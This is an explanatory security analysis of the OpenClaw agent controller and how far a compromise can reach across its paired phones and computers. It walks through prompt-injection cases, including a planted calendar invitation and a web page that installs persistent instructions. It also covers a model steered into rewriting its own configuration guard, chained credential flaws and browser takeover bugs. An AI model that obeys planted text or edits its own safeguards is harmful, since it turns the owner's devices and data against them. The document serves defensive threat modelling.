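# Privilege separation between AI agents and the devices they control

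## How a central AI agent commands phones and computers

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model. It sends the model a request and background text, carries out the actions the model's output calls for, feeds the results back, and repeats until the model produces an answer. Many agents act only on the machine they run on, but others run as a central program that sends commands to other machines, typically the phones and computers of one person or company. The controller is this central program and the machine it runs on. Its paired devices are the phones and computers enrolled with it. The operator is the person or team that owns the controller and may approve devices and commands.

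A central agent can look up a contact on a phone and compile software on a desktop in the same conversation. But someone who takes over the controller, or steers the model inside it, may be able to use every device it commands. Privilege separation is an old engineering technique that limits this risk by splitting a system into parts with different permissions, so that taking over one part does not give an attacker the permissions of the others.

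OpenClaw is a widely used controller whose code and flaws are public. Users install it on their own machine and talk to it through chat services such as Telegram, Slack or Discord. According to Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, it was first released in November 2025 as Clawdbot. It was renamed Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, then OpenClaw on January 29. Within weeks of the last renaming, it had more than 200,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub. Security researchers filed 470 advisories (notices of security flaws) against it between January 31 and April 15, 2026.

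### From a message to a device and back

OpenClaw calls its central program the Gateway and a paired device a node. According to *Nodes*, a page of the project's documentation, a node connects to the Gateway and exposes a command surface, which is the list of commands it offers. Nodes are peripherals that do not run the Gateway, and chat messages arrive at the Gateway, not at nodes. Most nodes connect over a WebSocket, a network connection that stays open so either end can send data at any time. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* says that each node identifies itself and lists its commands when it connects.

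Suppose the operator writes on Telegram, "If Thursday at three is free, put the dentist in my calendar." An Android phone in the fleet has two commands, one to read calendar events and one to add them, and the operator has allowed both.

The code that links OpenClaw to Telegram checks the sender against a list of permitted senders, works out which conversation the message belongs to, and places it in the Gateway's queue. A run then begins. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the software assembles the model's input from OpenClaw's base instructions, the instructions of any installed skills (add-on packages that teach the agent a task) and a set of context files. It adds the earlier conversation and sends everything to the model, which usually runs at an outside provider.

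The model can answer with text for the user or with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its parameters. Here it produces a call to read Thursday's events. This call is only output and has no effect until the agent runtime, the ordinary code around the model, acts on it. The runtime runs some tools itself, such as one that fetches web pages. It sends a call meant for a device to the Gateway as a `node.invoke` message.

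According to the May 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Nodes*, the Gateway forwards a command only if the device declared that command when it connected and the Gateway's policy for that type of device allows it. The calendar command meets both conditions, so the Gateway sends it over the open connection, and the phone's app reads the calendar and returns the events.

freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that the runtime then adds the result to the conversation as a new message and calls the model again. The model reads the events, finds Thursday at three empty, and produces a second call to add the appointment. That call follows the same path. On the third pass, the model writes a sentence for the operator, which the Gateway delivers to Telegram. The operator typed neither of the two commands sent to the phone. A harder task could involve hundreds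 of commands, since OpenClaw's default limit on a single run is 48 hours.

Commands to a computer follow the same route with one more stage at the end. The program on the receiving machine, the node host, can run shell commands, and so almost any program installed there. Before running a command, it compares the command with a list of permitted ones and checks whether someone has approved it. It then returns the output, any errors and the exit code. Suwansathit and colleagues note that the command runs with full access to the machine's files and processes unless it is confined by a sandbox (an environment that restricts which files, network addresses and system functions a program can use).

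### Text that changes the commands

Companies have administered computers from a central console for decades, often with more authority than an OpenClaw user would grant the agent. The difference is that a person writes those commands, either at the console or in a script beforehand. The script can respond to what a machine reports, but only in ways its author programmed. If a log file contains the words "delete the backups", the script handles them only as text to copy or count.

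In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey of 128 papers, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that developers largely program the workflow of traditional software in advance, while an agent can decide its workflow as it runs, based on the task and the input it encounters. In the dentist example, the phone's calendar entries went into the same context as the operator's request, and the second command depended on both.

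Other people can add events to that calendar. Suppose a stranger sends the operator an invitation for Thursday and writes in the description that any assistant reading it should look up a certain contact and text the details to a certain number. The model may ignore this, but nothing in the path guarantees that it will. If the model complies, the phone offers those commands, and the operator has allowed them, the contact search and the text message travel the same route as the dentist's appointment and pass the same checks, because each is a well-formed command from the legitimate controller.

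This is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material the model reads so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. Kim and colleagues distinguish an indirect form, in which the attacker plants instructions in web pages or documents that the agent later retrieves, from a direct form, in which the attacker controls part of the input given to the agent. The indirect form is more troublesome for a controller with paired phones, because someone other than the owner wrote so much of what a phone holds, such as notifications, text messages and invitations.

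An attacker who steers the model can issue only the commands the agent's tools provide, and the Gateway still applies its policy to them. An attacker who instead runs code as the Gateway can rewrite that policy and use any credentials the machine holds. The advisories mostly concern this second kind of attack. Suwansathit and colleagues assign 121 of the 470 advisories to the Gateway's connection interface and only 11 to the model's context. These counts are a poor guide to relative danger, because an advisory normally records a defect that a patch can fix, while a model can follow planted text even if the surrounding code has no defect.

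The same analysis treats corruption of the model's context as an attack stage that has no counterpart in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of intrusion techniques. The technique is new, but the weakness it exploits is much older.

### The confused deputy and least privilege

Hardy (1988) tells a story in *The Confused Deputy* about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write there. That directory also held the company's billing file. One customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing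 records.

The customer had no right to access that file but did not need one, because the compiler had its own. Hardy blames the compiler's "authority stemming from two sources", the customer who ran it and the staff who installed it, and its inability to mark which authority it was using for which file. The term "confused deputy" still means a program tricked into using its own authority on someone else's behalf.

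Tymshare's first repair was a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* describes as unforgeable tickets, each proving that its holder may access a particular object. With capabilities, the customer gives the program a ticket for the output file instead of the file's name, so a customer without a ticket for the billing records cannot make the program write its output there.

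An agent is a deputy in much the same position. It holds the operator's authority over the devices and reads text from anyone who can reach its inputs. In one respect, its problem is harder to fix than the compiler's, because the compiler's source code contained two separate write operations and a programmer could attach a different ticket to each. A language model receives the operator's request and the stranger's invitation as one sequence of text, and its next tool call may depend on any part of it. Some designs split the model's work in two for this reason.

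Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper is also the usual source for least privilege, the principle that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (reproduced in Levchenko, 2017, *Principles*). Their main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege.

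Under least privilege, Tymshare's compiler would have had permission to write to one statistics file instead of a whole directory, and the bills would have survived. A customer could still have tricked the compiler into overwriting the statistics, so least privilege limits the damage a confused deputy can do but does not prevent it from being tricked.

It is hard to limit a general assistant's permissions to those its job requires because the job, unlike a compiler's, isn't known when someone installs it. It depends on the next message. Operators who want the assistant to handle any request will tend to grant it broad permissions. Kim and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which more flexible agents can be attacked in more ways.

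The 1975 paper also describes "separation of privilege", which is different from privilege separation despite the similar name. It means requiring two keys, as a bank does for a safe-deposit box, so that no single deception is enough. An agent that must wait for a person to confirm a command follows this principle. Privilege separation means splitting one program into parts with different permissions. Its best-known example is the program that administrators use to log in to remote machines.

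### How OpenSSH split its server

OpenSSH is a free implementation of SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. Its server needs the powers of the superuser, the Unix account with unrestricted access, for as long as a connection lasts. It also has to process data from people who have not yet proved who they are. Before OpenSSH split these jobs between separate processes, one process did both, and a single programming error in the code that handled this data could let one of those people take full control of the machine.

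*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) divides the work between two processes. An unprivileged child process handles all network communication. It runs under an otherwise unused account and has an empty directory in place of the file system. A privileged parent process, the monitor, keeps superuser privileges and waits for requests from the child.

The monitor accepts only the requests in a short table, and each is valid only at certain stages of the login. At the start, the child may request parameters for the key exchange and a signature over that exchange. It may then request a check that the user name is valid, and after that it may make authentication requests, such as checking a password. If the child makes a request out of turn, the monitor terminates. The child never receives the server's private key. It sends the monitor the data that needs signing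 and gets back a signature.

After the change, two thirds of the source lines, counting outside libraries, ran without privileges. The change altered about 950 of 44,000 existing lines, added roughly 3,000 new ones, and caused no meaningful loss of speed. Provos and colleagues estimate that two thirds of future programming errors would therefore give an attacker no privileges. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code. Their better evidence is that the split would have contained five real vulnerabilities, some of them unknown when they wrote the code. OpenSSH has since made privilege separation mandatory.

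### What carries over to agents

Under privilege separation, whatever reads strangers' input should hold as little authority as possible. A small, carefully audited component should hold the rest, returning results without giving out the keys. OpenClaw's default layout partly reverses this arrangement. According to OpenClaw's July 2026 documentation, the Gateway's machine receives the messages, runs the model and routes the tool calls, so the same machine reads untrusted text and has the power to command devices.

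The node host looks more like a monitor because it runs on a separate machine and checks shell commands against its own list of approvals. But it is not fully independent, because OpenClaw's *Run commands on a node* instructs operators to add entries to that list from the Gateway, the machine from which the node host would need protection.

A fixed table of requests like OpenSSH's works poorly for an agent that commands phones and computers. Many phone commands resemble OpenSSH's requests, with a name and a few parameters, but the command that runs a program on a computer is a single entry whose parameter can specify nearly anything the computer can do.

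Even the narrow commands lack OpenSSH's other protection, a known order of events. A login follows a fixed sequence, so the monitor can detect that a second request for a signature during the initial key exchange is wrong. An assistant's commands have no such sequence, because the operator may want a contact search at any moment. A component that receives only the command cannot determine whether the operator's message or a stranger's invitation prompted it. It can check the request's form and whether policy permits it, but not whether anyone legitimate wanted it, a problem the SSH design never had to address.

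A closer parallel is SSH after login. The child process then takes on all the permissions of the user who logged in, and privilege separation protects the rest of the system from that user. It was never meant to protect the user's own files from a process running as that user, yet a personal agent works almost entirely with its owner's own data, such as the calendar, messages and documents it was asked to handle.

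Provos and colleagues also note that their design cannot on its own stop an attacker who controls the unprivileged child from opening network connections. The attacker may then exploit other machines that trust the server because of its network address. Moving from one compromised machine or account to others in this way is called lateral movement. On an ordinary network the attacker has to find those trust relationships first, but a controller normally maintains them, with a connection open to each online device and a record of the commands each one offers. The reach of a compromise is how far it extends from the controller, counted in devices, data and actions.

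## Working out what a compromised controller could reach

An operator can work out the reach of a compromise on paper before an attack happens. The operator first lists the devices, the commands each one accepts, the data those commands return and the credentials stored on every machine. The operator then lists the ways someone could get in and draws an arrow from each possible compromise to whatever it gives access to. To find the reach of one compromise, the operator collects everything its arrows point to, then everything those things give access to, and repeats this until a pass adds nothing new.

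In a small example invented to show the method, a software developer keeps an OpenClaw controller on a home server and has paired three devices with it. The devices hold ten kinds of data. The Android phone has contacts, a calendar, photos, text messages and its own location. The laptop has documents, saved email and browsing history. The build server compiles and publishes the developer's software. It has the source code and a key for signing updates so that users' computers can verify they are genuine.

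### The commands each device accepts

Before forwarding a command, the Gateway checks that the device declared it and that policy allows it. OpenClaw's *Node command policy*, as it stood on 26 October 2026, also requires the operator to have approved the command for that device. The device's operating system can still refuse the command.

The default policy for phones is mostly read-only. On both iPhones and Android phones, the Gateway may search contacts, read calendar events and reminders, fetch recent photos, and ask for location and motion data. On Android it may also search the call log, read notifications and act on them, and read and operate the screen.

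OpenClaw classes another group of commands as dangerous or privacy-heavy, and the operator has to add each one by name to the Gateway's configuration. These commands include taking photos and video, recording the screen, searching and sending text messages, and adding contacts, events or reminders. The dentist's appointment required one of these entries.

The phone has requirements of its own, which OpenClaw's *Node device commands* set out in September 2026. For an Android phone, the two sets of conditions combine like this:

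| Data or function | Gateway's default | What the phone also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reading contacts, calendar, reminders and recent photos | Allowed | Android's permission for that data |
| Location | Allowed | Location switched on in the app (off by default) |
| Reading and operating the screen | Allowed | Accessibility Control switched on |
| Searching and sending text messages | Needs opt-in | Android's SMS permission |
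| Taking photos or video | Needs opt-in | Camera permission, with the app open on screen |
| Recording the screen | Needs opt-in | A device that supports it |

Someone who edits the Gateway's configuration can remove the opt-in on text messages but cannot switch on location, because that setting is on the phone. The inventory should therefore list, for each device, both what the controller may do today and what it could do if someone rewrote its policy.

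A compromised controller may also be able to reach some data by more than one route. An operator might leave the text-message commands disallowed but grant access to notifications, where Android normally displays incoming texts, including login codes. Screen control gives even broader access, since a program that can read and tap the screen can open the messaging app.

On a computer, the operator can grant access to almost everything by approving one pairing request that declares the shell command. The default policy omits this command, but once approved it stays available whenever the machine reconnects. OpenClaw then runs shell commands without further approval. OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, as of 8 September 2026, describes this as an intentional default for an installation with a single trusted operator.

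In the example, the developer has approved shell commands on the laptop and the build server and left the prompts off. The phone's app has Android's permission to read contacts, calendar, photos and text messages, but not notifications. Location and Accessibility Control are off, and the Gateway's configuration does not allow the text-message commands. The developer's one precaution beyond the defaults is that the agent's shell and file tools work on the two paired computers but not on the home server.

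### Data and credentials on the controller

The home server also stores data. In *OpenClaw Threat Model*, Huang (2026) checked OpenClaw's code against a general list of threats in February 2026. He found access tokens, pairing credentials and API keys (the passwords that programs use with outside services) in unencrypted files. Full conversation logs stayed on disk until someone set up a schedule for deleting them. A contact the agent looked up last month may therefore still be on the server after the phone has gone offline. By default, OpenClaw also lets an agent that runs outside a sandbox read every other agent's conversations on the same Gateway.

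The machines from which people operate the controller hold other credentials, each with scopes, or named permissions. According to OpenClaw's *Operator scopes*, as it stood on 30 October 2026, the read scope covers status, logs and saved conversations. The write scope also allows sending messages to the agent, using its tools and relaying most device commands. The administrator scope includes all the others, and only it permits changes to the Gateway's configuration.

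An inventory should record where each credential is, because some are in unexpected places. For example, when a phone enrols with a setup code, OpenClaw can give it two credentials. One identifies the phone as a device, and the other is an operator credential with the read, write and approval scopes, so that the owner can use the phone to talk to the agent.

The Gateway's shared token or password also deserves its own entry, because OpenClaw gives the full default set of operator scopes to anyone who presents it in an ordinary web request, even if the request specifies fewer.

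### Ways into the controller

MITRE (2026), the organisation behind the ATT&CK catalogue, investigated four OpenClaw cases from January and early February 2026, each with a different way in. In the first, a researcher found hundreds of control pages open to the internet, read credentials from the configuration file, and chatted with the agent to get superuser access inside its container. In the second, another researcher published a skill with hidden instructions, which was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour. In the third, a single click on a crafted web link gave an attacker control of the Gateway. In the last, the security firm HiddenLayer planted text in a web page that led the model to run a script. The script added instructions to the agent's future prompts, so the attacker could keep sending the agent commands from a remote server.

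All four cases come from researchers, so they show that these routes work but not how often criminals use them. The exposed control pages show the stakes most directly. Jamieson O'Reilly, a penetration tester, warned on Twitter/X that a visitor to such a page could read every credential the agent used and months of private messages (Krebs on Security, 2026). The visitor could also filter or rewrite what the agent showed its owner, who might then have no sign that anything was wrong.

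Operators can start their own list with OpenClaw's built-in security audit, which is designed to check, among other things, whether strangers can message the agent, whether planted text could lead to shell or file access, and whether the Gateway is open to the network.

The study of 470 advisories by Suwansathit and colleagues gives a fuller list. They assigned each advisory to the component where the vulnerable operation takes place, and they mapped the components to six stages of an attack, from initial access to final damage. For representative flaws, they compared the code before and after the fix to find the cause. The advisories divide as follows:

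| Component | Advisories |
|---|---|
| Gateway's connection interface | 121 |
| Adapters for chat services | 119 |
| Checks on shell commands | 77 |
| Passing the model's calls to tools | 69 |
| Sandbox boundary | 39 |
| Plugins and skills | 28 |
| Model's context | 11 |
| Operating system, model provider and messages between agents | 6 |

Seven of the 121 advisories on the connection interface are rated critical and 47 high, more than for any other component. All commands to the devices pass through this interface, so a flaw there can expose the whole fleet.

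The counts also reflect where people looked and how often developers repeated a mistake. In the February snapshot of 190 advisories, the checks on shell commands had the most, with 46. By April the chat adapters had overtaken them, rising from 35 advisories to 119. Thirteen of the adapter advisories describe the same mistake, which developers made separately for different chat services. They identified permitted senders by a name that the sender could change. The table is most useful as a list of routes to check.

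### CVE-2026-25253 and ClawJacked

Two flaws that let a website take over the Gateway became public within a month of each other, and some accounts treat them as one. Security researchers give publicly known flaws CVE numbers so that everyone can refer to the same defect, but here the number has added to the confusion.

CVE-2026-25253 is the one-click flaw in MITRE's list. According to *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026) in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, OpenClaw took a Gateway address from a web link, connected to it without asking, and sent its access token there. An attacker who supplied the link could use the token to log in to the victim's real Gateway. Restricting the Gateway to connections from its own machine did not prevent the attack because the victim's browser made the outgoing connection, according to GitLab's copy of the advisory. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version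 2026.1.29.

*Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* (Luz, 2026) shows that ClawJacked needed no leaked token, because a script on any web page the victim visited could connect to a Gateway on the same machine and guess its password. The Gateway normally locked out clients after repeated failures, but it exempted connections from its own machine, including those from a browser. In the laboratory, Luz made more than 300 guesses a second, enough to try 100,000 common passwords in about five minutes. A long random token would have withstood guessing at that speed. A correct guess gave the script an administrator's session. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.25, less than a day after the report.

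Public records confirm that the two vulnerabilities are separate. NVD's *CVE-2026-32025 Detail* describes the password guessing and names 2026.2.25 as the first safe version. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.2.25* credits CVE-2026-32025 to "luz-oasis", and Luz works for Oasis Security. TechRadar's *'A human-chosen password doesn't stand a chance'* calls the Oasis finding ClawJacked and gives the same fixed version. RootShell (2026), however, filed the Oasis finding under CVE-2026-25253.

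An operator who relied on that account might have installed version 2026.1.29 and assumed that it stopped ClawJacked, which in fact worked until version 2026.2.25. In a diagram of what an attacker could reach, though, both flaws lead to an administrator's session on the Gateway.

### Five starting points

The many ways to break in lead to far fewer positions, and an attacker's position determines what the attacker can reach. For a controller with paired devices, five positions cover most cases: a model steered by injected text, a stolen limited credential, a stolen administrator credential, full control of the controller's host, and control of one device.

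An attacker who steers the model can use only the agent's tools, which in the example read the phone's contacts, calendar and photos and run shell commands on both computers. The Gateway's policy blocks access to the text messages, and the model should not be able to change that policy, but this protection has failed before. OpenClaw has a tool that lets an agent edit the Gateway's configuration, and the developers kept a list of settings that the model must not change. According to *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in OSV, a public database of open-source flaws, the configuration gained settings that were not added to the list. A steered model could then save changes to unlisted settings, including some that governed command execution and the forwarding of credentials.

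What a thief can do with a limited credential depends on its scopes. The read scope alone lets the thief see saved conversations and logs but not command any device. With the write scope, the thief can message the agent and ask it to do anything its tools allow.

The thief may not need to go through the model. In OpenClaw, only an administrator may relay four specific device commands, and the shell command is not one of them, so anyone with the write scope can apparently send it straight to a computer. If so, restrictions on the agent's tools would stop a steered model but not this thief. Approval prompts might not stop the thief either, since the operator credential on an enrolled phone includes the scope for answering them.

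A limited credential can also allow more than its scopes suggest. OSV records a flaw in OpenClaw, fixed in version 2026.3.24, that let anyone with the write scope change the list of people allowed to message the agent, a change intended only for administrators.

With an administrator credential, the thief can rewrite the policy itself. According to Luz, in February 2026 a session of this kind could change the configuration, approve new devices, install skills, schedule recurring tasks, and alter the lists of approved shell commands on paired computers. In the example, the thief would add the text-message commands to the Gateway's configuration and read the messages, because the developer has already given the phone's app permission to access them, but the phone's location would remain unavailable.

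Taking over the controller's host adds little to what an attacker can already do to the devices, which receive the same commands over the same connections. On the host itself, the attacker can read stored secrets directly from the files, even though the Gateway hides them when an administrator asks for its configuration. The attacker can also replace the software and edit the logs, which Huang found had no protection against tampering. An operator can revoke a stolen credential quickly, but recovering from a host takeover requires rebuilding the machine and replacing every credential that was on it.

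An attacker who controls a device always gets that device's data. Any further access depends on the credentials stored there. The build server has only a device credential, which carries no operator scopes, while the phone also has the operator credential from its setup code. Any compromised device can also send hostile text back to the model, which may let the attacker steer the model.

### How small flaws join up

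The arrows between starting points matter as much as the arrows from each starting point to its data. For example, Suwansathit and colleagues describe a chain of three flaws that leads from a model's tool call to code execution on a host.

The chain begins in the part of the Gateway that sends messages, which would connect to another Gateway at any address it was given, without checking the address. A tool available to the agent had the same fault, so the model could supply the address. An attacker who steered the model could make OpenClaw connect to the attacker's server, and OpenClaw sent its access token when it connected. With that token, the attacker could log in as an operator. The remaining flaw let an operator rewrite a computer's list of approved shell commands through the ordinary route for device commands. The computer would then run the attacker's program with the full privileges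 of the host.

Suwansathit and colleagues worked out the chain from the code changes that fixed each flaw. They describe the result as unauthenticated. The attacker does start without a credential, but still has to get the model to make the call. They also cite the advisory for CVE-2026-25253 for the address flaw, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026) lists the same code change under its own number, with a fix in version 2026.2.14, so this was another separate flaw.

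None of the three flaws was rated above high severity. A severity score describes one flaw on its own, so an operator who patched only critical flaws could have left the whole chain open. A diagram of the chain would run from a steered model to a stolen credential to control of a host, and blocking any one step would have broken it.

### Counting reach in the example

The table shows how many of the ten kinds of data an attacker can reach from each starting point in the constructed example. It assumes that every check works as OpenClaw describes it, that neither computer holds an operator credential, and that no device stores a login for another. It counts only data the attacker can fetch from the devices, so it leaves out old copies in the home server's logs.

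| Starting point | Phone (of 5) | Laptop (of 3) | Build server (of 2) | Total (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model steered by injected text | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Stolen limited credential, read scope only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stolen limited credential, with write scope | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Stolen administrator credential | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Full control of the controller's host | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Control of the build server | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
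| Control of the laptop | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Control of the phone | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |

An attacker who plants text for the agent to read can reach nearly as much here as one who takes over the home server, mainly because of the two computers. Once the developer has approved shell commands on them and left the prompts off, anyone who can direct the agent can get everything on those computers.

The phone has the highest total. Someone who controls it completely can switch on location, which the controller cannot do, and can use the stored operator credential to direct the agent on both computers. A developer who treated the phone as a peripheral would miss this.

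Changing a single setting can change the totals. If the developer let the agent run shell commands on the home server too, as OpenClaw does by default, a steered model and a stolen write credential would each reach nine, because a program running there could edit the Gateway's configuration. If the laptop held a login for the build server, an attacker who controlled the laptop would reach five. If the developer confined the agent's shell tool to the build server, a steered model would reach only five, but an administrator credential would still reach nine because its holder could lift the restriction.

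A count also treats all data as equally valuable. The signing key is one item in ten, yet an attacker who has it could send a malicious update to everyone who uses the developer's software.

OpenClaw would not regard the narrow gap between eight and nine as a defect. It describes the Gateway and its devices as "one operator trust domain with different roles" and treats commands to a paired device as trusted actions by the operator. The project closes reports of prompt injection unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox. Roles and scopes do not change this position, since OpenClaw's *Identity and roles*, as it stood on 9 September 2026, describes roles as a way to organise people who already trust each other.

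There are good reasons to state the boundary this plainly. One person who owns all the devices has no hostile users to separate, and an operator who knows that scopes are not a strong barrier will not rely on them as one. But a stranger can gain influence inside the trust domain without a login by planting text, and OpenClaw itself advises operators to assume that someone can manipulate the model and to limit the damage.

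For strong separation, OpenClaw recommends separate Gateways under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines. If the developer moved the build server to its own controller, which shared no credentials with the home server, an attacker could no longer reach the signing key by planting text in the phone's calendar.

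## Pairing devices and issuing credentials

A separate controller for the build server would protect the signing key only if nobody could enrol a machine on that controller, or get an administrator credential from it, without the developer's agreement. The pairing procedure controls both enrolment and the issuing of credentials. It starts when a device creates a key and ends when the operator revokes the device's credential, possibly years later.

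### From a key to a working credential

Suppose the developer sets up the new controller and adds the build server by hand. The node host on the build server creates a private key and a matching public key. The private key stays on the machine, and others can use the public key to verify that a message came from the holder of the private key. The node host connects to the Gateway, which records a pairing request. According to OpenClaw's *Pairing*, the request expires after five minutes. If the device tries again with a different key, role or set of scopes, the Gateway replaces the request with a new one under a new number. A developer who approves a request by its number therefore can't accidentally approve details that changed in the meantime.

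Once the developer approves, the build server gets a device token, a secret it presents each time it reconnects. The Gateway now recognises the machine but will not yet forward commands to it. OpenClaw's *Node pairing*, as it stood in November 2026, describes a second approval, which covers the commands themselves. When the build server reconnects, the Gateway compares the commands the server declares with those the operator has approved, and records a separate request for anything new. This request doesn't time out. The Gateway drops any commands sent before the approval instead of saving them.

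Admitting a device establishes which machine the controller is connected to, and approving the device's command surface determines what the controller may do on that machine. Admission mainly exposes the controller to risk, because an admitted device can send it data, while approving the command surface mainly exposes the device.

The build server may stay the same machine for years, but a software update can add a command at any time. If admitting a device also approved its commands, that update could let the controller do more without anyone agreeing to it. Before version 2026.3.31, some devices did offer their commands once they were admitted, without separate approval.

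The second decision can also require more authority, depending on which commands the device offers. Anyone with the pairing scope may approve a device that offers no commands. Approving a device that offers ordinary commands, such as reading a calendar, also requires the write scope, and approving one that offers the shell command requires the administrator scope.

### Five ways to approve a device

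Approving every device by hand is slow, so OpenClaw has four alternatives, three of which can approve the first set of commands at the same time.

| Method | What it establishes | Approves the first commands too? | Who can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | Someone with the right scopes agreed | No | Anyone whose request the approver mistakes for another |
| Setup code | The device had a recent secret from the Gateway | Yes, for a computer using an administrator's setup link | Anyone who gets the code first |
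| Key check over SSH | The key belongs to an account the Gateway can log in to | Yes | Anyone who controls that account |
| Network address | The connection came from a listed address | No | Anyone with a machine at such an address |
| Silent local approval | The connection came from the Gateway's own machine | Yes, except for browsers | Another user or a hostile program on that machine |

Manual approval depends on what the approver checks. OpenClaw's Mac app shows each request's name, platform, source address and requested access, and highlights shell commands and administrator access. But a device supplies its own display name, so a hostile machine can call itself "build-server". The public key is better evidence of the device's identity, since the approver can compare it with the key the node host reports on the real machine.

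A setup code contains the Gateway's address and a secret that works once and expires after ten minutes. For a computer, the setup link can also include a fingerprint of the Gateway's certificate, so the computer can check that it has reached the right Gateway. The code needs the same care as a password. If the operator requests one through Telegram, it arrives as a chat message, and anyone who reads it in time can use it.

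When used on a computer, a setup link created by an administrator approves the device and all the commands the device first declares. These include the shell command, which by default runs without further approval.

The operator credential that a phone gets from its setup code now includes the administrator scope by default if the connection is encrypted. The operator can leave that scope out by choosing "Limited access", and OpenClaw leaves it out automatically for unencrypted connections on a local network. The phone in the earlier example has the limited credential. With the full one, an attacker who controlled the phone could also rewrite the Gateway's policy and approve new devices. OpenClaw labels full access as recommended, but an owner who only wants to talk to the agent from a phone has little reason to choose it.

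The SSH check gives the strongest evidence about the device. The Gateway logs in to the device, gets the node host's ID and public key, and approves the request only if both match. A machine that merely shares the device's address fails the check. OpenClaw turns this method on by default, but it works only where the Gateway's account can already log in to the device without a person typing a password. Anyone who takes over the controller's host can probably use the same login, and neither the Gateway's policy nor the node host's approvals would restrict that login. The operator can reduce this risk by configuring OpenClaw to use a separate account and key for the check, and SSH to restrict that key to a single command.

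Approving devices by network address relies on a kind of trust that Provos and colleagues warned an attacker could exploit from a compromised server. OpenClaw turns this method off unless the operator lists the permitted addresses. Even then, the method applies only to new devices that request no operator scopes, and someone still has to approve their commands.

Silent local approval relies on weaker evidence but grants more access. By default, a trusted program on the Gateway's machine can pair a new device and later widen its role and scopes without a prompt. OpenClaw's rationale is that anyone with ordinary access to that account could already read the Gateway's shared token. That assumption is fair on a computer with one user but poor on a shared Mac, or where someone has an SSH key that only permits forwarding network connections, because those connections also appear local. In either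 case, the operator can change a setting to require explicit approval for every new device.

The ClawJacked attack exploited the same trust through a browser. According to Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability*, once the web page's script had guessed the password, the Gateway accepted the script as a trusted device without asking the owner. OpenClaw's current rules exclude browsers from automatic approval of commands. They also require explicit approval when a connection shows signs that a proxy forwarded it from elsewhere.

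### The rule for issuing scopes

The Gateway can issue a credential with any scope, which puts it in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. If it checks only what it is able to issue, or only what the device may have, a caller with few permissions can use it to get more. OpenClaw's rule for credentials that carry operator scopes sets two limits:

issued scopes ⊆ approver's scopes ∩ device's approved scopes

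Here ∩ means the scopes that both sets contain, and ⊆ means every issued scope must be among them. The approver's scopes limit what that person can grant. The device's approved scopes prevent a routine operation, such as replacing an old token, from giving the device more access than the operator approved.

A new device has no approved scopes, so the approver's scopes are the only limit on the first approval. Whatever the approver grants then becomes the device's limit. If the device later requests more scopes, the Gateway creates a new request that someone with the necessary scopes has to approve, unless silent local approval applies.

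The administrator and write scopes include others, so the Gateway has to take that into account before comparing the sets.

Suppose the developer gives a colleague a credential with only the pairing scope. The colleague asks for new tokens for two devices that are already paired. One is a laptop with administrator approval and the other is a tablet with approval only to read. The rule gives these results:

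| Token requested | Within the colleague's scopes? | Within the device's approved scopes? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator token for the laptop | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Pairing token for the laptop | Yes | Yes | Issue |
| Pairing token for the tablet | Yes | No | Refuse |

The colleague can approve a new device that requests no operator scopes, but not one that requests even the read scope, because the colleague doesn't have that scope. If the colleague also has an administrator credential, OpenClaw's command-line tool may retry a refused approval with the administrator scope. The Gateway checks the new attempt, so the retry does not break the rule, but the colleague may not notice that the approval needed an administrator.

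The formula limits which scopes a caller can issue but not which devices the caller can manage. OpenClaw now limits device management with a separate rule. A caller who logs in with a paired device's token and lacks the administrator scope may manage only that device's entry. A colleague who logged in this way from another machine could not replace the laptop's token at all.

### How the rule failed in 2026

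In February 2026, a client with the Gateway's shared password or token could attach a new device identity and claim administrator scope before anyone approved the device. OSV's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j* lists versions 2026.2.22 to 2026.2.24 as affected. The password or token was already a powerful secret, and the flaw's severity score is only 5.3 out of 10.

The next flaw was more serious because it let a caller with limited permissions become an administrator. NVD's *CVE-2026-32922* (2026) describes a failure in token rotation, which replaces a device's token with a new one. As Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-27151* explains, the Gateway compared the requested scopes with the device's approved scopes but not with the caller's. In the example, the Gateway would have issued the administrator token in the first row, which would have let the caller control the Gateway and run programs on connected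 computers. OpenClaw added the missing comparison in version 2026.3.11.

That fix did not cover approving new requests. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-35639* (2026), someone with the pairing scope could still approve a device for scopes they lacked themselves. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-30535* (2026) reports that version 2026.3.22 fixed this by passing the approver's scopes to the approval function and making it reject any request that exceeded them.

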